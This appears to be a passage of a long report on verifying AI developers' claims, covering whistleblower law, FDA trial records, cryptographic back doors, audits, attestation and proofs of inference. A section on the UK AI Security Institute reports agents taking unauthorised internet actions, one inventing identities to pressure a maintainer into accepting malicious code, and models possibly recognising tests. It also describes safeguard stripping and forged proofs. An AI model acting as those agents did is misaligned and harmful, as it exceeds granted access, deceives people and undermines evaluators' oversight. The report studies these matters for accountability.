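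OpenAI said that its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told reporters that it had found a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). An internal memo praised the researchers' contributions and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. OpenAI did not say which policies the researchers had broken or what information they had mishandled.

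No one disputes that all three worked on safety, or that OpenAI dismissed them at about the same time after an internal investigation. Korbak and Balesni say they communicated closely with people outside the company, and Wang says she opened a message that was not meant for her. The main disagreement is therefore over whether they broke the rules, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed other people for the same conduct.

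In September, each of the three researchers had posted in favour of pacing AI development or about safety concerns, and Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. But according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for pacing, so supporting it can't by itself explain why OpenAI chose these three. The company may still have enforced its rules more strictly against outspoken staff. The best evidence would be OpenAI's records of how it treated other employees who shared information in similar ways, but nobody outside the company has published a review of them.

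The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because employees don't know what the three did wrong. Suppose ten people know about a problem and each independently has a 5% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. OpenAI could limit this effect by publishing clear rules for working with outside evaluators, as the three researchers asked it to.

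*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight existed. These requests, unlike a subpoena for documents, do not oblige the company to comply.

### What whistleblower laws cover

Bommasani and colleagues advised California in 2025 that protecting whistleblowers would be one of the main ways to increase transparency. The state adopted whistleblower protections in SB 53. The European Union extended its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

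| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Proposed |
| People covered | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, or serious dangers to public safety, health or national security |
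| Where they can report it | State attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act | The company or an authority, and in some cases the public | The company, federal authorities or Congress |

California's AI law defines "covered employee" narrowly. An engineer who sees a colleague falsify a safety result may not qualify, because managing that risk is not the engineer's job. An older state law protects employees generally when they report illegal conduct, but it helps less when the danger they report breaks no law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments restricted eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

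The EU directive covers more people and sometimes allows them to go public, for example if an authority has failed to act within three months or the danger is imminent. But it protects only reports of breaches of law, a limitation criticized in the 2024 letter, and it is unclear how much it would help an employee in San Francisco. Grassley's bill would protect reports of serious dangers even when no law forbids them.

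Employees also have to show why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Retaliation in such a case is almost impossible to prove without access to managers' messages. SB 53 makes this somewhat easier. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The EU directive also puts the burden of proof on the employer.

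These rules might not have helped the three researchers. SB 53 does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom an employee can report. The researchers also describe their contacts as ordinary work, not reports of wrongdoing. A company could therefore be free to dismiss an employee for telling METR something the employee could safely have told the attorney general.

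A new federal law could strengthen or weaken the protection employees have under state law. LaCasse reported in September, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, that senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill, largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned and gone public with fears about losing control of AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care but also override state AI laws. Californian employees could have less protection than they do now unless the final text keeps or replaces SB 53's protections.

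### The antidepressant trials that regulators knew about

Whistleblowers often take their evidence to a regulator, but the public may learn nothing more about it. The law may require officials to keep a company's information confidential. A regulator may also want to stay on good terms with a company that supplies information voluntarily, or it may have its own mistakes to hide.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) measured how much the public record on 12 antidepressants differed from the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved the drugs between 1987 and 2004. Companies had to tell the FDA which trials they planned to use in an application and how they would judge success. The FDA therefore knew about trials that never appeared in a journal, and could notice if a company later chose a more flattering measure.

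The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's verdict on each trial with what doctors could read about that trial.

| FDA's verdict | Published in line with the verdict | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) looked positive in print. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. Most of the difference came from trials that were never published, but 11 articles presented a disappointing trial as a success.

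The missing trials also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers often express a drug's benefit as an effect size, the difference in average improvement between the drug and a placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. On a depression scale with a standard deviation of eight points, those figures mean benefits of about 3.3 and 2.5 points. Each drug still did better than a placebo overall.

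Outsiders could get these files from the FDA. Its reviews of the four newest drugs were on its website, and colleagues of Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer who knew what such files contained, had obtained the reviews of the other eight through freedom of information requests. But few doctors would have thought to look for them, and the agency did not correct the journals. The evidence became useful to the public only when outsiders compared the FDA's reviews with the journal articles, trial by trial.

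Turner and colleagues could not tell from the files whether companies and researchers had held back the negative trials or journals had rejected them. In a follow-up published in 2022, Turner and other colleagues examined four newer antidepressants and found that about half of the negative trials had appeared in journals as negative, compared with three out of 36 in the earlier study.

### Two cryptographic standards

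Government agencies can also withhold information about their own work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes cryptographic standards that companies around the world use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, has helped write some of them. Two of these standards contained numbers whose origin the NSA had not explained.

Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST published in 2006, is a method for generating the unpredictable numbers that encryption needs. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but cryptographers considered it infeasible to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number s and repeats two steps:

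1. Calculate sQ and output most of its x-coordinate.
2. Calculate sP and use its x-coordinate as the next secret number.

Some number e always exists for which P = eQ. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng*, that whoever chose the points could have chosen e first. That person could break the generator. The output leaves out only 16 bits of the x-coordinate, so an attacker can recover sQ by trying about 65,000 possibilities. Multiplying it by e gives

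e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP,

which reveals the next secret number and every output after it. About 32 bytes of output are enough.

Shumow and Ferguson found the possible back door 14 months after publication, because anyone could read the standard. But they could not determine from it whether the NSA knew e, and they did not accuse the agency of planting the back door. Companies continued to use the generator. Evidence of intent came six years after their finding, in September 2013, when the *New York Times* reported that classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST then advised against using the generator and withdrew it in 2014.

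The other case concerns a set of elliptic curves that NIST adopted as a standard in 2000. The NSA had generated each curve by putting a starting number, called a seed, through a scrambling function that makes it impractical to choose a particular curve and work back to its seed. But if the NSA had secretly known how to break one curve in a million, it could have found a weak curve by trying about a million seeds. Nobody had found such a weakness, but the NSA had not explained where the seeds came from, and some people suspected a back door.

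In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for finding where the ECDSA curve seeds came from. Searchers followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase, without success. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal model had found the source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Valsorda reproduced the result, which makes a back door much less plausible.

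Someone who assumed the worst about the NSA's silence would therefore have been right about Dual_EC_DRBG and probably wrong about the seeds. Unexplained numbers are a good reason to investigate or to use something else, but they don't prove wrongdoing. The agency could have prevented a quarter-century of suspicion about the curves by publishing the program that produced the seeds.

### What AI regulators keep confidential

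AI regulators are beginning to build up files like the FDA's. The law will keep most of them from the public.

- In California, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The largest ones also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they use internally. SB 53 exempts both from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents.
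- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The report goes to a state office and not to the public.
- In the European Union, developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice send the AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models, along with reports of serious incidents. They have to publish only a summary of the model report, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce risks. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

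There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. An incident report may describe a security hole the developer has not yet closed, and companies may report more frankly if they don't expect their reports to be published. But nobody could repeat Turner's study with such material. If California's annual report recorded 12 incidents, readers could not tell whether 12 developers had one each or one developer had all 12. They also could not compare an incident with what the developer was telling customers at the time.

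Government AI institutes, which test models but do not regulate them, have published more. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes released joint test results for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026) describes an incident in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing, which the institute reported in August 2026. In 10 of 122 test runs that began on 25 July, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. A reviewer noticed the code and rejected it.

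The institute acknowledged that it was partly to blame, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. To its credit, it published this ten days after the tests began. But its count alone does not show that Mythos 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the comparison also depends on how many runs each model had.

A later analysis illustrates the value of a second tester. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. If Anthropic had investigated alone, the public might have heard only one explanation.

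### Anthropic and the UK institute

The UK institute has no legal power to demand a model. About a month after the institute described Mythos 5's behaviour, Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests. By 25 September, Anthropic had declined a second time and OpenAI was also expected to withhold a model, Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

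*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wanted American officials to review new models from the two companies first, "because they're American companies". This offers another explanation for what the timing might suggest was Anthropic punishing the institute for an embarrassing report. It is less clear whether it also explains the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models, and growing concern about how little the public knew of the Trump administration's AI security framework.

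Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 12 October that the institute would keep its access to models before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). A developer or the US government could still withdraw that access at any time, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful, though its August report was hardly timid. The dispute also shows that governments, like companies, can restrict outside scrutiny. If only one government's testers see a model and they publish nothing, the public can't tell whether they found a fault, missed it or agreed to keep quiet.

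### Documents, testimony and courts

Publishing methods and data works best against false results and selective reporting. If a developer had to list its safety tests before running them and then publish every result, outsiders could see which results were missing, much as Turner did. If it also had to publish dates, delays would be harder to hide. But published research seldom reveals what managers knew, why they acted or whom they threatened.

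In another antidepressant case, a 2001 journal article described paroxetine as effective for depressed teenagers. The trial behind it, Study 329, had not shown a significant benefit on either of the main measures chosen beforehand. *Restoring Study 329*, a 2015 reanalysis of the patients' data by Joanna Le Noury and colleagues, found that the drug was neither effective nor safe for them. Anyone with the trial plan and the data could have discovered this, but the data could not show that the manufacturer had understood the problem. That emerged from an internal document from 1998, leaked to the press in 2004, which contained advice that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the trials had not demonstrated the drug's efficacy.

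Courts can force companies to hand over such documents. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over the use of their books, a judge's ruling in June 2025 disclosed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. If the company had published a list of the books it held, authors could have found their own titles, but the list might not have revealed where the copies came from or that a co-founder had known one of the downloaded collections was pirated.

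The dismissals at OpenAI are a dispute of this kind. Published model data could not establish why the company acted, but managers' messages, written policies and sworn testimony might. Courts are slow, however, and the parties often settle before a judge makes the evidence public. Somebody also has to suspect enough to sue, perhaps because an outsider finds something odd in published work or an employee is willing to talk.

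## Can a claim be checked without publishing what is dangerous or secret?

Most checks on a developer would be easier, and would come long before any lawsuit, if it published its methods, data and weights. But rivals could then copy work the developer had paid for, and criminals could study its safeguards or strip them out of their own copies of the model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a version of Meta's Llama 2 until it stopped refusing harmful requests. The retrained model kept its general abilities. A developer that regrets releasing weights can't take them back, as Runway found with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

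In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness would mostly benefit society in the short term, because it spreads useful technology. But he worried about the period when developers are close to building very advanced AI. A leading developer that publishes its methods loses some of its lead, and may then lack time for safety precautions. For example, a developer that is 12 months ahead can spend six months on extra safety work and still finish first. If publication cuts its lead to three months, a less careful rival would overtake it during that work. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety methods and goals, but had doubts about openness on code, science and perhaps abilities.

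His argument assumes that secrecy preserves a long lead and that the leader would use it for safety, but neither is certain. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026, even though the leading developers publish little about their methods. Outsiders would also have trouble finding out if a secretive leader used its extra months for something other than safety.

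### When publication helps attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued that published research can help attackers more than defenders, depending on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether a good defence exists and how easily that defence spreads. Computer-security researchers often favour disclosure because a software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to its users. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing this conclusion, since some kinds of misuse, such as fooling people with a cloned voice, have no such fix.

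Suppose defenders need F months to fix a weakness, and attackers would need A months to find it themselves. If the discoverer publishes everything at once, attackers can exploit the weakness for F months. Warning only the defenders reduces that to F − A months, or to zero if A is larger than F.

| Weakness | F | A | Months of exposure if published | Months of exposure if kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
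| Ordinary software bug | 1 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Flaw in a cipher used everywhere | 48 | 2 | 48 | 46 |

Secrecy prevents all the harm from the bug but very little of the harm from the flawed cipher. It can even be more harmful than full publication if defenders don't believe a warning they can't check and so start work more than A months late.

Advocates of open models reply that critics often count harms that would have happened anyway. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found that existing studies were too weak to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. Their criticism of the evidence was fair, but weak evidence of a risk doesn't show that the risk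 is small, and open models have become much more capable since.

Marginal risk also depends on how well closed models resist misuse. The GAO investigators who got past the safeguards of four chatbots in under 12 hours could have done much the same with an open model. But a closed developer can repair its safeguards and ban accounts, while an open-weight developer can do neither for copies that people have already downloaded. The case for releasing weights is strongest for models whose worst uses are tolerable without safeguards. It gets weaker as models become more dangerous, even though the most dangerous models most need outside scrutiny.

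The four main ways to check a claim while keeping sensitive material private are confidential audits, supervised access, cryptographic or hardware proofs, and results that a computer can check. All four still require trust in somebody or something.

### Confidential audits

Financial auditors read a company's private accounts and publish only their opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI developers. Because some audits are much more thorough than others, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an auditor's verdict deserves.

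| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence the auditor gets | What readers must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; written statements from the company; interviews with key staff | The company's statements |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Also samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, some training data, past incidents and interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
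| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Also white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, internal messages about safety and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, physical tests of chips and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat or an unknown attack on well-studied cryptography |

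An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-3 auditor could say that the company had done no secret training runs above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues think the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud.

At AAL-2, for instance, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests. Suppose the company ran 200 tests and falsified ten results. An auditor who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. But if the company left those ten off the list it gave the auditor, the chance is zero. Only the higher levels, with their monitoring and unrestricted access, are designed to find tests and training runs that the company never mentioned.

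In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and governments invested soon. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including staff interviews and internal records, although its access was incomplete. The cost figures are loose guesses. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have experience of audits but also an interest in demand for them.

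When an audit is confidential, the public depends on the auditor's competence, independence and freedom to publish. The disputes over redaction at OpenAI and Anthropic were about that freedom to publish.

### Supervised access

A developer could let vetted researchers study its private material under supervision, rather than rely on one auditor's verdict. The US Census Bureau has done this for decades with confidential records about people and businesses. Researchers apply with a specific project, work in secure facilities, and swear to protect the data, which they can go to prison for leaking. Officials check the results before releasing them.

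An AI developer could run a similar facility for its training data. A researcher could search the data for the 500 questions in MATH-500 and leave with only a count of how many it contained. This would have settled the question about Qwen2.5-Math without Alibaba publishing the data. For more sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system analyse the material and report a summary. Somebody would then have to check the AI's work, which METR found difficult during the Hugging Face investigation.

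Supervised access protects secrets well, but few people can use it, so it loses much of the advantage of many independent checkers. Better access might make each person more likely to find a flaw, but other researchers can't repeat the work unless the facility admits them too.

The visitors also have to trust that the data in the room is what the developer used. A company could remove embarrassing files before the visit. To address this, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic between a data centre's computers. A cryptographic tool called a commitment would stop the operator from changing the records. Inspectors would then draw random samples from them and examine the samples on computers with no outside connection.

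### Commitments and sealed chips

The usual way to make a commitment is with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer that publishes the hash of a file can't swap the file later without people noticing.

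Suppose a developer wants to prove that it set the pass mark for a safety test before running the test, without telling anyone the mark in advance:

1. It writes "The model passes if it refuses at least 95% of requests" and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the hash of this text.
3. After the test, it publishes the text itself, and anyone can compute the hash and compare.

If the developer had lowered the mark to 80% after seeing the results, the hashes would not match. Without the random number, readers could discover the mark early by hashing the same sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched.

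A commitment proves that the developer has not changed its statement, but the statement could have been false from the start. The developer could also publish one hash for a score of 95% and another for 80%, then reveal only the one it prefers. So somebody needs to keep a public list of the commitments and ask about any that the developer never reveals.

Commitments can also identify a model. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, that gives the result of a run and the hashes of the program and weights used. A developer could load its secret weights and an evaluator its secret questions, and both would get a signed score without seeing each other's material. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1.

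Readers of such a score have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the computer. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory is enough to extract the secret signing keys from Intel and AMD servers. Anyone with those keys can forge attestations. The attack requires physical access, which a developer has to its own computers, so an evaluator would need to guard the machine or use one in a neutral data centre.

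### Proving which model answered

Mathematics can replace some of this trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, someone could prove that they know two whole numbers that add up to 5 without revealing whether they are 1 and 4 or 2 and 3.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that applies this idea to AI models. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights. It can then supply a proof with each reply that the committed model produced those words, without revealing anything about the weights. This would have been useful in the Reflection 70B affair, when testers suspected that Matt Shumer's private service was really running Claude. Shumer could have tried to prove that the answers came from a particular set of weights.

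Making a proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing the reply, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. These figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and are for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Each request is also limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, according to Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. This is still a large improvement on the zero-knowledge methods that *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described in February as thousands of times slower than running a model normally.

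A provider wouldn't have to prove every reply. Razzaq notes that FlashProve makes its proofs after the replies, so customers could pick replies at random and demand proofs for only those. With one proof per 1,000 replies, the extra GPU time falls to about 7%. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, 500 random checks would have a 99% chance of catching it. This requires customers to treat a missing proof as a failure.

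The method still requires some trust. The team used Lean, the proof-checking language, to prove that its protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A valid proof under the protocol also shows only which weights produced a reply, not that the model is safe or that it was trained on the data its developer described.

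### Checking a training run

Claims about training are harder to verify because training takes far more computing than producing a single reply. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that takes less computing than repeating the whole run. The developer saves regular checkpoints and commits to them, along with its code and the order of its training data. A checker then chooses a few stretches of training, repeats each one from the checkpoint before it, and sees whether it ends up at the next checkpoint.

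If the run has 1,000 stretches, repeating 30 of them takes about 3% of the original computing. A developer that had misreported the data in 100 stretches would have a 96% chance of being caught, but one that had misreported a single stretch would have only a 3% chance. The checker can't require an exact match, because processors may add numbers in a different order each time and round them slightly differently. A careful cheat could hide small changes within the margin the checker allows.

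The checker needs to see the data and have enough processors to repeat the work, so this method still depends on confidential access. It also can't reveal a training run that the developer never disclosed. To find one, inspectors would need a reliable count of the developer's chips and records of what each chip did. Brundage and colleagues include cryptographic records of training among the evidence for AAL-3. In January, they did not think anyone could yet carry out AAL-3.

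### Google's secret circuit and the forged proof

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support its claim about a dangerous discovery. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, announced that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. They wanted people to replace that cryptography in time but did not want to give attackers instructions, so Google published a proof that it had a suitable circuit (a sequence of quantum operations) without publishing the circuit.

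Two weeks later the security company Trail of Bits produced a false proof that passed Google's check. The checking program was supposed to count Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long an attack takes. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits found that deliberately giving an operation an invalid code made the program carry it out without counting it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a forged proof for a supposed circuit with no Toffoli gates, less than half as many operations as Google's circuits, and slightly fewer qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

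Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stood. A claim of zero Toffoli gates was obviously absurd, but a forger who claimed a believable number could have fooled everyone. Ryan found the bugs because Google had published the checking code, even though it kept the circuit secret. This arrangement resembles Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

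The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, used Google's earlier papers to work out how to build circuits that need similar resources. Gidney, who had helped discover the original technique, expected something like this. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he gives three reasons why such secrets don't last or aren't worth keeping. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and criminals learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He now thinks researchers should publish openly.

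Bischoff adds in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that other scientists can't build on a method they can't see. Gidney's experience may not apply to every discovery, since Google's own papers contained the main clues. But using it in the earlier calculation gives a value for A of about two months, far less than the time needed to replace the world's elliptic-curve cryptography. Google's proof was probably more useful for convincing defenders than for holding back attackers.

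### The Riemann hypothesis

Sometimes a developer can publish a result in full and keep only its methods secret. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all.

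Lean's small core program checks whether each step of a proof follows from earlier steps and a few basic assumptions of mathematics, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Anyone with the proof file and a powerful enough computer can run this check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also used a computer to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

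None of these people needed to trust Alpöge or Anthropic, or to see Claude's weights, its training data or Alpöge's prompts. They did have to trust Lean's core program, although independent checks reduce the chance that a bug in one program let a false step through. They also had to make sure that the statement at the end of the file was the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is only a few lines long, and mathematicians have agreed on what the hypothesis says for more than a century.

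Other results are harder to state. The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses this in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), which covers two cryptographic attacks that Claude helped find. One broke HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Anyone could check this attack by running the code on a weakened version of HAWK and seeing whether it recovered the secret key. The other was a subtle speed-up of an attack on a reduced version of AES. A Lean proof could help confirm it, but experts would first have to check that the theorem described the attack correctly.

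Most safety claims are even further from anything a computer can prove. Nobody knows how to write "this model will not help a terrorist" as a mathematical statement about 400 billion weights. Machine checking of the Riemann proof also left some of Anthropic's claims untested, such as how much of the work Claude did and how much computing it used. Machine checking is the strongest of the four methods where it applies, but it applies to few of the claims developers make about themselves.

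### The cryptography announcement

Two weeks after the Riemann proof, in a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Outsiders could not check these discoveries at all. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

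Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published the attacks on HAWK and reduced AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that those attacks did not affect any system in use. The December findings concern algorithms that people rely on now, so publishing a working method could have let attackers use it at once. Anthropic could release the Riemann hypothesis result because nobody could misuse it.

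Officials vouched for a discovery before the companies' statement. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that on 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Whitehouse said his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and that the NSA should answer questions about who had made it and why the details were secret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, also reports that the NSA briefed the British agency.

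This confirmation has some value because the British agency has expert cryptographers and no models to sell. But it gave the public nothing to check, and the news reports don't show whether its staff tested the weaknesses themselves or relied on the NSA's briefing. People who doubted Anthropic and OpenAI could now trust a government agency instead. Some will hesitate because of the NSA's part in Dual_EC_DRBG, although the NSA was suspected of hiding a weakness in that case, and here it was telling people to abandon weak algorithms.

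The companies' behaviour is better evidence that they believe what they said. They had planned to finish moving their systems to the newer standards in several years' time, but now intend to finish by mid-2027, which will require money and staff. Others still can't judge from this how serious the weaknesses are.

Secrecy may not protect the public for long because, as the companies pointed out, "American labs are not the only research labs". Britain's deadline for moving its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, about four years away. If a foreign laboratory or intelligence service finds the same weaknesses within a year, it could have three years to exploit any systems that are not moved until the deadline. Faster replacement would therefore do more good than secrecy, and organisations are more likely to pay for it if they have solid evidence that the threat is real.

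A zero-knowledge proof might have supplied that evidence, but it would probably have had to identify the algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI could have published a hash of their written findings without revealing anything, but their joint statement does not include one. Once the important systems had moved to the newer standards, the companies could have released the documents, and anyone could have checked them against the hash to confirm what the companies knew in December 2026 and whether they had described it honestly.

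## Does being caught change what developers do?

An outsider who proves that a developer's claim is false, or that its model is dangerous, usually can't make the developer fix anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on 18 November 2026, is the most thorough count of how often AI companies act on the risks that third parties find.

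### What 449 evaluation reports led to

The team collected 449 reports on the most advanced AI models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, but many of these gave a company nothing to fix. The team therefore narrowed them down:

- It classed 211 findings as adverse. These were empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer, and they described a possible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own published safety frameworks.
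- Of the findings it assessed for company responses, 179 met criteria for significant risk that it had set in advance.
- For 154 of those 179 (86.0%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented in public. That leaves 25 with such a response.

A response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, so a general promise to keep improving safety would not count. The company also had to document the measure publicly and attribute it explicitly. Using the developers' own frameworks to identify hazards was sensible because it makes it harder for a company to dismiss the evaluators' concerns as trivial.

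Governments did little more. The team found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.
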